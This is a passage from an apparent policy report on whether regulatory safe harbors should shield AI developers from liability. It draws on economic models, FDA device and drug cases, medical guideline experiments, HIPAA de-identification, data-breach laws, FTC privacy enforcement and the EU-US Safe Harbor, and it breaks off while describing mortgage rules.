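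Some invented numbers show how the argument works. An accident does $100 million of harm. Unsafe firms have a 10% chance of causing one, and a $3 million precaution would halve it. Safe firms have a 5% chance, which the precaution would not change. Courts misjudge one firm in four. An unsafe firm will take the precaution only if skipping it would cost at least as much in expected damages. The lowest damages *d* that achieve this satisfy

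10% × 75% × *d* = $3 million,

which gives *d* = $40 million. A safe firm rightly skips the precaution, but it still has a 5% chance of an accident followed by a 25% chance that the court will wrongly blame it. Its expected damages are $500,000. If it expects to earn less than that, it will not launch its product, however much other people would have benefited. If damages equaled the full $100 million of harm, it would need to earn $1.25 million.

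The regulator can help by identifying safe firms in advance, so that courts can reduce the damages those firms face. In Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, the best reduction depends on whether society still gains when the regulator clears an unsafe firm by mistake. Such a firm will skip the precaution and cause $10 million of expected harm. If its product is worth $12 million to society, society still gains, and the best policy is complete immunity for every firm that the regulator clears. If the product is worth only $9 million, society would be better off without that firm, and the best policy is to reduce damages rather than eliminate them.

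Suppose in the second case that firms expect to earn anything from $400,000 to $9 million. Damages of $32 million would cost a safe firm $400,000 on average, so every safe firm could stay in business. A careless unsafe firm would face $2.4 million, and the less profitable ones would drop out. This discount is worthwhile only if the regulator is very accurate, though. If earnings are spread evenly over that range, about 97% of the firms it clears must be safe, because full damages would have kept only about 1% of safe firms out of the market. The argument for protection is much stronger when there is evidence that lawsuits are keeping many good products off the market.

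Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that compliance should bar later suits only when an activity is so valuable that society would want even negligent firms to continue it. They suggest that vaccines and treatments for terminally ill patients may qualify, and that aircraft maintenance does not. They expect such cases to be "relatively rare". On this reasoning, immunity for AI would have to depend on how the AI is used. A triage model might qualify in a region with hardly any doctors but not in a well-staffed city hospital.

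The argument fails if firms capture the full value of what they do, because courts can then produce the right amount of both care and activity by making firms pay for all the harm they cause. The argument can even reverse if an activity does wider damage that lawsuits do not cover, since too many firms may then take it up, and regulation that discouraged some of them would help.

The model leaves out firms that cannot pay damages and regulators who might serve interests other than the public's. It also includes only one precaution, which everyone knows about, and assumes that each firm knows whether it is safe. Nobody in the model can discover a new danger or omit an unlisted test, so it does not address the problem in the triage case.

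### Keeping liability on top of regulation

A legislature can also require a process and still let victims sue. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each method costs to run. Developers usually know the most about their own models, which favors liability. Regulation is favored when firms couldn't pay for the harm or when the harm couldn't be traced to them.

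Since each method has its own weakness, Shavell argues in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) that using both is generally better. An earlier working-paper version, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), sets out the reasoning in full. Firms differ in the harm *h* that they could do, and each knows its own figure. The regulator knows only how *h* varies across firms, so it has to set one standard for all of them, and the best single standard is the one that suits a firm of average danger. Under liability, a firm chooses its care *x* to minimize

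*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, *q* is the chance that victims sue, and *y* is the firm's assets. Dangerous firms take more care than others, but all firms take too little if *q* is below 1 or if *h* is greater than *y*.

Suppose three new firms have the same accident chances as A, B and C. They could do $40 million, $80 million and $300 million of harm respectively, and each can afford to pay for the harm it does, but victims sue only 60% of the time.

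| Rule | Care by the $40m, $80m and $300m firms | Total care plus expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liability alone | $0, $1m, $4m | $23.0m |
| $3m standard alone | $3m, $3m, $3m | $23.7m |
| $2m standard plus liability | $2m, $2m, $4m | $22.4m |

When the regulator acts alone, its best standard is $3 million. When firms also face lawsuits, the most dangerous firm voluntarily spends $4 million. The regulator can then set the standard for the other two firms alone, and $2 million suits them better. Shavell shows that the best standard is generally lower when firms also face lawsuits, as long as the threat of lawsuits makes some firms exceed the standard.

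Schwartzstein and Shleifer cite Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) for the point that regulation can bring firms closer to the right precautions when courts make mistakes and damages equal harm. For example, an enforced minimum of $3 million would bring firm B's care up to the right level, even if courts still found it liable just as rarely. It would not stop firm A from overspending, because A already spends more than the minimum.

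A regulator may also know things that firms do not. In an extension of Shavell's model, only the regulator knows about a danger common to all firms. The firms underestimate it, and a required standard can make up for that. For example, a verifier that had seen test results from forty triage models might recognize a weakness that each developer had taken for a rare fault in its own model.

Adding immunity to a combined system can reduce the care firms take. If compliance with the $2 million standard barred all suits, the most dangerous of the three firms would cut its spending on care from $4 million to $2 million, and its expected harm would rise from $8.4 million to $15 million. The total of care and expected harm across the three firms would rise from $22.4 million to $27 million. Raising the standard to $3 million would bring that total down to $23.7 million, still more than under liability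 alone. But if victims sued only 20% of the time, no firm would go beyond a $3 million standard even without immunity, so granting it would not reduce anyone's care.

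## What happened when product and medical rules protected those who complied?

American courts usually treat compliance with safety rules as evidence of care rather than a full defense, mainly because most of those rules set only a minimum. An agency may also have written a rule before a danger was known, or may lack enough inspectors to enforce it.

Logue (2010), in *Coordinating Sanctions in Torts*, offers a test for when compliance should be a full defense. Lawsuits are redundant if a regulation sets both the least and the most that firms should do and the agency fully enforces it. A lawsuit then only adds legal costs and may push firms into wasteful precautions. If the regulation is just a minimum, or the agency enforces it only in part, lawsuits can still improve safety. The verifier's checklist in the triage case would fail this test because it omitted something the developer should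 have done.

The threat of lawsuits also gives manufacturers a reason to pay for information about a device's risks. Horvath points out in *Medical Device Dangers* that this information is expensive to produce, and that patients, doctors and insurers all depend on manufacturers for it.

### A catheter and a drug label

In 2008 and 2009 the US Supreme Court decided two cases about products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, and it protected the manufacturer in only one of them.

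Charles Riegel sued Medtronic after one of its catheters ruptured in his coronary artery during heart surgery. The catheter had premarket approval, which the FDA grants only after its most demanding review of medical devices. The agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application, according to the Justice Department's brief in the case, *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*. It could request samples and more data and consult outside experts before deciding whether there was "reasonable assurance" that the device was safe and effective. The review covered the device's design, labeling and manufacturing specifications. After approval, the manufacturer needed the FDA's permission for any change that would affect safety.

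The Court ruled against Riegel by eight votes to one. A 1976 statute bars states from imposing requirements on devices that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones, and the Court held that this ban covers claims for damages. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists strict liability and negligence in design, testing, manufacturing or labeling among the claims the ruling can bar. A patient can still sue a manufacturer that departed from what the FDA approved, because that claim adds nothing to the federal requirements.

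Devices that had a lighter review get less protection from lawsuits. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed lawsuits over the design of a pacemaker part that reached the market because it resembled devices already on sale. The FDA spent an average of only 20 hours on such reviews.

The second case, *Wyeth v. Levine*, concerned Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth. A clinician gave it to Diana Levine by "IV push", injecting it straight into a vein instead of using a drip. The drug entered an artery, and she lost her forearm to gangrene. Wyeth argued that a jury could not find the warning inadequate because the FDA had approved the label. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because FDA rules allowed Wyeth to strengthen the warning without waiting for permission and there was no evidence that the agency would have rejected a stronger one. The Court said the manufacturer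 "bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times".

New drugs also go through a long FDA review, so the outcomes did not differ simply because the agency had looked harder at the catheter. Drug law has no clause like the one that defeated Riegel's claims. The FDA also seems to have paid little attention to the question in Levine's case, which was whether IV push was too dangerous compared with a drip. A regulator can study a product for years without considering the risk that later leads to a lawsuit.

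Economic theory might have favored protecting different products. *Litigation and Regulation* (2009), an early version of Schwartzstein and Shleifer's work on useful products that firms never launch, suggested while *Wyeth* was still pending that barring lawsuits might make sense for vaccines and other drugs. The Court protected devices but not drugs, largely because Congress had worded the two statutes differently.

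### Michigan's immunity for drug makers

Levine would probably have lost in Michigan. Under a 1995 state law, a drug did not count as defective if the FDA had approved it and the drug and its label matched the approval. Companies lost the protection if they had bribed FDA officials or withheld information that would have led the agency to refuse approval. No other state gave drug makers such broad immunity. Michigan repealed the law in 2023, and the repeal took effect in 2024.

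There seem to be no published measurements of how the law affected drug safety. Comparing Michigan with other states would probably not reveal much, because companies sell the same drugs with the same labels across the country. Michigan has about 3% of the US population, so immunity there removed only a small part of the damages a company could expect to pay. The law gave companies little reason to change how carefully they tested drugs, but it left injured people in Michigan without compensation they might have won elsewhere.

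A state that offers AI developers a safe harbor could run into the same problem. If the safe harbor covered only claims in that state's courts, a developer selling nationwide would still need to take care because it could be sued in other states. A safe harbor in California would have a larger effect because the state has about 12% of the US population.

### Medical devices after *Riegel*

*Riegel* is easier to study, because it changed the law nationwide and affected some devices much more than others. In *Responses to Liability Immunization*, Gentry and McMichael (2020) compared high-risk device categories, where immunity is worth more to manufacturers, with low-risk ones. After the ruling, approvals rose in high-risk categories relative to low-risk categories. Manufacturers apparently responded to immunity by raising their activity level.

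Whether patients benefited is less clear. Some of the additional devices may have been valuable treatments that fear of lawsuits had kept off the market, while others may have been ones that a manufacturer facing lawsuits would rightly have considered too dangerous. Gentry and McMichael also found changes in how doctors treated patients, as one would expect if liability had moved from manufacturers to doctors.

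*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) examined the relationship between lawsuits and new products. Lawsuits over devices with premarket approval declined after 2008, according to a Cato Institute research brief (2024). The study also used a database of adverse event reports, previously hidden from the public, that covered 100 product categories from 1999 to 2019. Whether reports were public significantly affected the likelihood of litigation, and more litigation was associated with fewer new products. This is consistent with *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, which found that innovation in medical implants fell after their suppliers' liability risk rose.

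These studies measured approvals, treatment patterns, lawsuits and new products, but not injuries, and the evidence on whether *Riegel* made devices more or less safe is thin. Comparing adverse event reports from before and after the ruling might not settle this. If Horvath is right that lawsuits push manufacturers to look for risks, immunity could reduce the number of reports even if injuries increased. The possible harm is large enough to justify a better study. Horvath puts the toll from devices over one recent ten-year period at up to 83,000 deaths and 1.7 million injuries, so even a 1% increase in injuries would mean about 17,000 more.

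### Maine's guidelines for doctors

Safe harbors for doctors have had a different purpose, which is to stop doctors from doing too much. GAO's *Medical Malpractice* (1993), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, explains that expert witnesses establish the standard of care in each case, so doctors do not know in advance what a court will expect. Many order unnecessary tests to protect themselves, a habit known as defensive medicine. The American Medical Association estimated that this cost $15 billion in 1989. These doctors resemble firm A, the invented firm that overspends on care because it is unsure what courts will require.

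Doctors are also partly like firm B, which victims can rarely hold liable. GAO cites studies from California and New York suggesting that only about one malpractice error in eight to ten leads to a claim. A doctor might therefore order too many X-rays and still take too little care to avoid errors that patients never discover.

The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Establish the Rural Medical Access Program* (1990) set up a five-year experiment to reduce defensive medicine. It eventually covered anesthesiology, emergency medicine, radiology, and obstetrics and gynecology. Doctors who joined could use compliance with about 20 official guidelines as an affirmative defense. One guideline set out when emergency doctors should X-ray an accident victim's neck. Many doctors X-rayed almost everyone, although a conscious patient with no neck pain or neurological signs is very unlikely to have a fracture.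 Patients could not use a guideline against a doctor who had ignored it unless the doctor raised it first.

Doctors held two-thirds of the seats on the committees that chose the guidelines, and most eligible doctors took part. Participation ranged from 58% in anesthesiology to 90% in obstetrics and gynecology, according to *Medical Malpractice* (Mello and Kachalia, 2016), a review of malpractice reforms for a body that advises Congress on Medicare.

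But hardly anyone used the defense. After five years, the state knew of only one claim in which a participating doctor had invoked a guideline. By 2000 the legislature had extended the experiment and then let it lapse, and no court had tested the defense. Mello and Kachalia cite an estimate that the guidelines covered just 3% to 4% of medical practice in Maine. Doctors had signed up for the protection, but their lawyers and insurers decided whether to use it, and defense lawyers were reluctant. They doubted that a guideline would match the facts of a real case and worried that jurors would think badly of a doctor who seemed to be working from a checklist.

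The experiment was also hard to evaluate. GAO's *Maine Practice Guidelines* (1995) concluded that there was too little data to tell whether defensive medicine had declined, partly because the main insurer kept its records in six incompatible systems. A federal evaluation, which Mello and Kachalia summarize, used medical records and surveys instead. It compared obstetric care in Maine in the four years after the experiment started with care there in the five years before, and with care in Vermont and New Hampshire.

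Cesarean rates fell among participating doctors, but they fell at least as much in the comparison groups. Participants did improve more than other doctors at following the guidelines on fetal distress, and they kept better records of their compliance. The evaluation did not examine whether babies were healthier as a result.

Only one doctor in five reported changing anything because of the experiment, and many said they were already following the guidelines. A safe harbor won't make people more careful if they already meet its terms. The experiment could still have reduced unnecessary treatment, but only 38% of doctors thought it had lowered their malpractice risk, and 25% thought it had reduced defensive medicine. Florida began a similar program for cesareans in 1994, and only 20% of obstetricians took part.

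### What a safe harbor would have changed in Oregon

For *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (2014), Allen Kachalia and colleagues reviewed closed malpractice claims in Oregon and considered how each might have ended if a safe harbor had protected doctors who followed guidelines.

The table combines results from four accounts of the study: the published abstract; AHRQ's *Carilion Medical Center*, a page of project summaries from the federal agency that funded the work; Flansbaum's *Are safe harbors the answer to medical malpractice?* (2015); and Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor*. The figure of 41 is the reported rate of avoidable injuries, 63.1%, multiplied by the 65 claims in which doctors did not follow a guideline.

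| Oregon claims, 2002 to 2009 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Claims in the sample | 907 |
| Claims behind the main results | 266 |
| An existing guideline applied | 133 |
| The doctor followed the guideline | 68 |
| Following it may have contributed to the injury | 6 |
| The doctor did not follow the guideline | 65 |
| Following it could have prevented the injury | About 41 |

A safe harbor would have changed the result in the doctor's favor in only about three of the 266 claims (1%). Mello and Kachalia explain that guidelines applied to only about 15% of the full sample, even though the researchers counted every guideline in a large national collection. When doctors had followed an applicable guideline, they usually won without a safe harbor.

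Flansbaum reports that another 5% of claims could have ended in payment. This might happen if patients could use guidelines against doctors who ignored them. On these figures, a rule that let both doctors and patients use guidelines in their favor would have helped more patients than doctors.

The possible effect on injuries was much larger than the effect on lawsuits. Following guidelines could have prevented about 41 injuries and may have contributed to six. But the study did not test whether legal protection would lead more doctors to comply. In a survey of more than 2,000 Oregon health care providers, 82% agreed that a safe harbor would make them follow guidelines more closely. The Maine result, in which one doctor in five reported a change, is probably a better guide because those doctors were describing what they had already done.

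The six claims in which a guideline may have contributed to the injury are a reason to be wary of full immunity. Doctors who were certain of protection would have less reason to depart from a guideline when it did not suit the patient. Mello and Kachalia think blanket immunity is unworkable in any case, because someone has to decide whether the guideline applied. A guideline might cover "uncomplicated" back pain, and a patient's expert could argue that the pain was complicated. The woman in the triage case would have a strong argument for this, because her back pain came from a heart attack.

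The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers whose summaries of the law influence courts, recently approved a weaker form of protection. *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (Hall, 2025) explains that under the Institute's first Restatement of medical malpractice law, a relevant and authoritative guideline can be prima facie evidence that a doctor met the standard of care, meaning it is enough to establish the point unless the patient rebuts it. Two prominent lawyers for patients object that this is unfair because patients do not get the same help when a doctor has ignored a guideline. Hall replies that malpractice law gives professional standards more weight than ordinary negligence law gives to industry standards.

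### How much of this applies to AI?

*Riegel* could apply directly to an AI system that received premarket approval as a medical device. If the triage model had received that approval, the woman probably could not sue over how the developer tested it, unless the developer had departed from what the FDA approved. But the FDA would have spent months examining the model itself, whereas an AI certificate may show only that a developer followed a certain process.

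Reviewing forty AI triage models as thoroughly as the FDA reviews high-risk devices, at 1,200 hours each, would keep about 23 people busy for a year. If every developer released four versions a year, and each version needed a new review, the work would take more than 90 people.

The catheter in *Riegel* was also a fairly stable product. AI developers often revise their models, and customers find uses for them that no reviewer considered. A law could end a model's protection whenever the developer made a significant change, but a developer that discovered a flaw might then delay the fix to stay protected. If the law instead let developers make changes freely, they would be much like Wyeth, which could have strengthened its warning at any time. The reasoning in *Wyeth* suggests that a developer with that control should remain responsible for its model. The argument is weaker for models that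 people download and run themselves, because the developer cannot update every copy.

AI also has few standards as mature as clinical guidelines. Maine chose specialties with well-established national guidelines but still covered only a small part of medical practice. A safe harbor based on specific AI precautions would probably leave at least as many gaps, so it might affect very few lawsuits.

Legislators could avoid the gaps by protecting any developer whose overall approach to managing risk passes an audit. This would cover many more cases but provide less assurance about each one. Maine's X-ray guideline specified what a doctor should do for a particular kind of patient and was based on studies of actual injuries. An audit of a developer's general process could protect decisions that the auditor never examined, such as releasing the triage model with a known flaw. The protection would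 also depend on a competent auditor, and the faulty certification of breast implants shows that this is not guaranteed.

Legal protection could make the standards worse. Mello and Kachalia warn that medical societies might weaken their guidelines if they knew doctors could use them in court. AI developers that help write technical standards would have the same temptation. Hall's argument for trusting professional standards gives AI developers little support, since it depends on the special weight that malpractice law gives to the medical profession. In an ordinary negligence case, a court can still decide, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, that a whole industry has been careless.

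Maine's experience suggests that a new safe harbor may have little effect on behavior until a court has upheld it. Lawyers might advise an AI developer to get the certificate but keep its other precautions in case the protection failed. Early results could then make the safe harbor look harmless, because developers might not cut back on those precautions until they had won the first few cases.

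## What happened with safe harbors in privacy and data security?

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds American hospitals, insurers and the contractors that handle data for them. To share patient data without revealing who the patients are, these firms can either follow a checklist or rely on an expert's judgment. Once a firm has "de-identified" data by either method, HIPAA's privacy rule no longer restricts what anyone does with it.

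### A list of 18 items or an expert's opinion

Under HIPAA's Safe Harbor method, a firm removes 18 kinds of identifier, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists in its guidance. They include names, phone numbers, full-face photographs, every part of a date except the year, and most locations smaller than a state. The firm may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover.

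Under the other method, Expert Determination, someone with suitable statistical knowledge decides that the risk of identifying a patient is "very small" and records the reasons. HHS gives no number for "very small" and requires no particular qualification. The expert considers who will receive the data and what else they could look up. For example, HHS notes that voter lists, which can link names to birth dates and ZIP codes, were free in North Carolina but cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin. The same patient data could therefore be riskier in North Carolina. The expert judges each case on its facts, as a court would, but does so before any harm occurs and while working for the firm.

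Most firms use the list. NCVHS's *Recommendations on De-identification of Protected Health Information under HIPAA* (2017), a letter from the committee that advises HHS on health data, says experts cost more and are in short supply. *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor* (Krzyzanowski and Manson, 2022) adds that the expert method has vague documentation requirements and puts a lot of pressure on the expert. There seem to be no good figures on what each method costs or how many firms use it.

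The list is easy to follow, but it makes the data less useful. A researcher who knows only the year of each hospital visit cannot tell whether flu admissions rose in January. Krzyzanowski and Manson describe a similar problem with maps, which often need more local detail than the list allows. They also found that researchers disagree about what the ZIP code rule means. Some share less than they could, while others interpret the rule in ways that may put patients at risk. An expert has more freedom. For example, HHS says an expert could approve releasing one dataset with detailed locations and rough ages, and another with rough locations and detailed ages, so long as nobody could combine them to identify a patient.

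A tailored approach can also find risks that the list does not mention. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* (El Emam, Arbuckle and colleagues, 2012) describes how a team prepared the insurance claims of 113,000 patients for a public contest to predict hospital stays. The team worked out how an attacker might proceed, removed patients with stigmatized or rare and visible conditions, and cut back the records of patients with unusually many claims. An outside researcher analyzed a draft and showed that a provider's pattern of treatments might reveal the hospital, so the team hid the codes of providers with unusual patterns. They estimated that an attacker would have a 0.84% chance of re-identifying a patient in the final dataset, below their limit of 5%. A team that only went through the 18 items on the list could easily have missed these problems, much as the verifier's checklist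 in the triage case missed unusual symptoms.

### How often does re-identification work?

Estimates for data that meets the Safe Harbor list range from about one person in 10,000 to one in four.

The lowest figure from an actual attack is 2 of 15,000 patients correctly identified, in an attack that HHS commissioned. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) found 14 published attacks on data of all kinds, and the HHS attack was the only one on health data that met HIPAA's requirements. *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule* (Benitez and Malin) reached a similar result from census data, estimating that between 0.01% and 0.25% of a state's people would be unique on the basic demographic facts that the list allows. The highest state figure is 25 times the lowest, although firms in every state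 follow the same list.

Later researchers looked beyond demographics. For *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues took data from a study of pollution in California homes and edited it to meet the Safe Harbor list. The edited data still described the houses, because the list doesn't cover features such as the number of rooms. A separate team compared these details with property tax records that cost $35 and correctly named 8 of 32 participants in one community.

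In *Risks to Patient Privacy*, Yoo, Thaler and colleagues matched hospital records to local news stories about people who had been in accidents. Under Maine's and Vermont's own privacy rules, 69 of 244 people named in Maine stories and 16 of 47 in Vermont stories matched exactly one record. Editing the records to meet the Safe Harbor list reduced the risk but still left eight such matches in Maine and five in Vermont.

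These results measure different risks. The HHS figure suggests that someone attacking a million records in bulk would identify about 130 patients. The other two studies show what can happen when an attacker knows more about the people in the data, such as the details of a car crash. They were also small, and the pollution study did not involve medical records. Nobody seems to have tested the list against an expert's method on the same data. The 0.84% for the contest data can't fairly be compared with the HHS figure, because it assumes an attacker who already knows some of a patient's medical history.

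A fixed list also goes out of date. *Best Practices in Evolving Privacy Frameworks for Patient Age Data* criticizes the rule that groups everyone aged 90 or over, which hasn't changed even though people now live longer. The grouping can also fail to hide a patient's age when someone links datasets from different years. A patient who was 89 five years ago and is "90 or over" today must be 94. Experts can deal with such changes by putting an expiry date on their opinions, and HHS says some do.

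Firms may also fail to remove items that are on the list, especially from doctors' free-text notes. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which one AI tool found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while tools that used dictionaries found 97%. A firm that used the weaker tool could wrongly believe it was in the safe harbor.

### What a firm must not know

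A firm loses the Safe Harbor method's protection if it has "actual knowledge" that the remaining data could identify someone. HHS's examples include a record that lists a patient's occupation as former president of the state university and a record of a multiple birth so large that it made the news. Knowing about research on re-identification does not count as actual knowledge. A firm could read Sweeney and colleagues' study and still release similar data, as long as it had not concluded that someone in its own data was identifiable.

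Like the RISE Act's exception for recklessness, this exception does little about problems that a firm has not found. A hospital that manages to re-identify its own patients must fix the data before releasing it under the Safe Harbor method, but a hospital that never tries can release the data as it is. The exception therefore discourages firms from ignoring known problems but gives them a reason not to look for others.

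It may not even do the first of these well. NCVHS heard evidence that firms often misunderstood the condition or did not follow it. The last of the 18 items, "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code", should also make firms think about what is unusual in their data, but NCVHS heard that this analysis was generally weak or missing. Firms seem to have followed the specific parts of the list and neglected the parts that required judgment.

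### Ohio's defense for firms that suffer a data breach

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives businesses an affirmative defense after a data breach, against tort claims that poor security led to it. To qualify under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a business must have and follow a written security program that "reasonably conforms" to a recognized framework, such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The defense does not cover breach of contract.

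The act handles change better than HIPAA's list does. When the body behind a framework revises it, businesses have a year to conform to the revision. NIST published a new version of its main cybersecurity framework in February 2024, so a business that relied on the old version had until February 2025 to switch.

However, the act offers less certainty than a checklist. Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, a law firm's note to clients, notes that frameworks such as NIST's have no standard certification, so a business may struggle to prove that it conforms. A court must also decide whether the program suited the size of the business, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of better tools, much as it would in a negligence case. And because many breaches happen when someone skips a step, a business may not have followed its own program. The defense may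 mostly help firms that would have won anyway, as the Oregon study suggested for doctors who followed guidelines.

Other states have adopted versions of the idea. Connell Foley, another law firm, notes that Utah became the second in March 2021.

| State | Year passed | Who can use it | Protection for following a framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ohio | 2018 | Businesses | Affirmative defense to tort claims |
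| Utah | 2021 | Individuals and businesses | Affirmative defense to tort claims |
| Connecticut | 2021 | Businesses | No punitive damages, unless the firm was grossly negligent or worse |
| Iowa | 2023 | Businesses | Affirmative defense to tort claims |
| Texas | 2025 | Businesses with fewer than 250 employees | No punitive damages |

Texas adjusts its requirements to the size of the business. Businesses with fewer than 20 employees need only simple measures such as password policies and staff training, which might attract firms that would find a full framework too expensive. In 2024, Tennessee blocked class actions over data breaches unless the firm was grossly negligent or worse. It didn't require firms to follow any framework, so they get the protection without having to take any extra care. The same year, Florida's governor vetoed a bill similar to Ohio's, arguing that it would encourage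 firms to do the minimum.

There is little evidence on who is right. No court seems to have decided a reported case based on Ohio's defense, and there seem to be no published measurements of how many firms adopted a framework because of it or whether those firms had fewer breaches. Many breach cases settle, or fail because customers cannot show they were harmed, before a court would consider the defense. Firms also adopt these frameworks because insurers and customers ask them to. A national company has only a weak reason to change its security for a state with about 3.5% of the US population. Even so, some state AI laws now refer to risk frameworks in a similar way.

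### The Federal Trade Commission judges each case

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) judges whether each firm's data security precautions were reasonable and has no general checklist. Firms have long complained that they cannot know which precautions count as reasonable until the agency accuses them.

The hotel company Wyndham made this argument in court. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they stole the card details of more than 619,000 guests, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The agency alleged that Wyndham had stored card details in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls where it should have.

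In 2015 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the case go ahead. It held that Wyndham had enough notice because the law required firms to weigh the likelihood and size of the harm against the cost of better security, a test close to Judge Hand's formula. The court added that Wyndham could hardly have been surprised after the second attack, and that the FTC had already published a security guide and complaints against other firms.

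LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, had more success. An employee had installed file-sharing software that exposed a file on about 9,300 patients. An administrative judge found no proof that this had harmed anyone or was likely to, but the FTC's commissioners overruled the judge and ordered LabMD to set up a reasonable security program. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw out the order because it "says precious little about how this is to be accomplished", so a judge could not enforce it without guessing what it required. The court did not decide whether LabMD had received fair notice before the leak. LabMD had stopped operating in 2014, four years before the ruling.

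The FTC has since written more specific orders. It had already tried to clarify its expectations in 2015 with a guide that drew lessons from more than 50 cases. This fits Kaplow's point that a vague standard becomes more like a rule as people learn how officials will apply it. An AI developer would have to wait for a similar body of cases, and by then its models might be quite different from the ones those cases covered.

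It is unclear how much care this approach produces. The FTC had brought only about 50 cases in more than a decade, and it usually cannot fine a firm for a first offense of this kind. A firm that expected no lawsuits from customers would look more like firm B, which underspends because it rarely has to pay, than like firm A, which overspends out of fear. The threat is much larger for a firm already under an FTC order. LifeLock, an identity protection company, agreed in December 2015 to pay $100 million to settle claims that it had violated an earlier order.

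LifeLock had certificates showing that it met the payment card industry's security standard. A majority of the FTC's commissioners, with one dissenting, said such certificates were important but were not enough to show that a firm's security was reasonable. Yet under Wyndham's settlement, announced the same month, the FTC would treat Wyndham as complying with the order's main security requirement if it passed annual audits based on the same industry standard, with some additions. This was in effect a safe harbor for one firm, written after the FTC had found out what that firm had done wrong.

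### Children's privacy programs

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 created a different kind of safe harbor. Private organizations can ask the FTC to approve their privacy guidelines for websites and apps that children use. The FTC then treats companies that follow the approved guidelines as complying with the agency's children's privacy rule. The organizations check whether their own members follow the guidelines.

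The protection is valuable to companies. In 2016 New York's attorney general found trackers on children's websites run by Viacom, Mattel, JumpStart and Hasbro. The first three paid a total of $835,000, but Hasbro paid no penalty because it belonged to an approved program. Membership had not kept the trackers off Hasbro's site, so its visitors did not get the privacy the program was supposed to provide.

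Some of the organizations did not check their members properly. TRUSTe, which ran one of the programs, paid the FTC $200,000 in a settlement announced in 2014 over allegations that it had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews of companies that displayed its privacy seals. The economist Benjamin Edelman had already found that the seals were a poor guide to whether a site was trustworthy. In 2017 TRUSTe paid New York another $100,000 over claims that it had not properly checked children's websites for trackers. The FTC first removed an organization from its approved list in 2021, about 20 years after the first approval. That organization, Aristotle, left after the agency warned that it might not be monitoring its members well enough.

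Companies could also claim the benefits of a safe harbor program without belonging to one. The FTC accused Miniclip, a games company, of continuing to claim to be a member for about four years after its membership ended in 2015. Amendments to the children's privacy rule in 2025 require each program to publish its member list and report more to the FTC. A public list makes false claims easier to catch, but it doesn't show whether members follow the guidelines.

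### The EU-US Safe Harbor

False claims were a bigger problem in the EU-US Safe Harbor, which began in 2000. European law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries with weaker privacy protection. The program let an American company receive data from Europe if it declared each year that it followed a set of privacy principles. The US Department of Commerce kept the list of members, but no official had to inspect a company before it joined. More than 4,000 companies belonged by 2015.

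Galexia, an Australian consultancy, found 206 organizations falsely claiming to be members in 2008, and 427 in 2013. The FTC brought no cases under the program until 2009. It eventually brought 39, nearly all against companies that had never joined or had let their membership lapse. Such cases are easy to prove, because anyone can compare a company's website with the official list. Finding out whether a company handles data as it promised takes much more work, so enforcement gave companies much more reason to renew their paperwork than to protect data.

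The Safe Harbor program ended for a different reason. In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's data protection regulator about Facebook's data transfers to the United States. Edward Snowden had just revealed how American intelligence agencies collected data from technology companies. The regulator refused to investigate, partly because the European Commission had already decided that the program gave adequate protection.

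In October 2015 the European Court of Justice ruled that regulators must be free to examine such complaints, and it struck down the Commission's decision. The program's principles bound companies, but American national security law overrode them, so a company could follow every principle and still have to hand over data. The Commission had approved a process without making sure it protected people from the main danger, government access to their data.

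Members lost their protection immediately, though regulators gave them until the end of January 2016 to find another legal basis for their transfers. In June 2016 Hamburg's regulator announced fines for three companies that had been too slow to switch, including €8,000 for Adobe. Many other companies had moved to standard contract terms approved by the Commission. The next EU-US program, Privacy Shield, lasted from 2016 until the same court struck it down in 2020. A third program began in 2023 and survived its first court challenge in 2025.

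## What happened with safe harbors in finance?

Mortgage lenders record the price, size and repayment of nearly every loan, so researchers can study how lenders respond to a safe harbor in much more detail than is possible in privacy regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required American lenders to check that borrowers could afford their mortgages, and gave lenders extra legal protection for loans that met certain conditions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) wrote the detailed rule, which took effect in January 2014.

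### The ability-to-repay duty and the qualified mortgage

Before making a loan, a lender must decide, reasonably and in good faith, that the borrower can repay it. The lender must consider eight factors, including income, employment, other debts and credit history, and check the information it uses against reliable records. A borrower can sue over a breach for up to three years, and can raise it at any time as a defense against foreclosure. The CFPB estimated that damages would average almost $30,000 in a lawsuit and over $50,000 in a foreclosure defense, plus both sides' legal costs.

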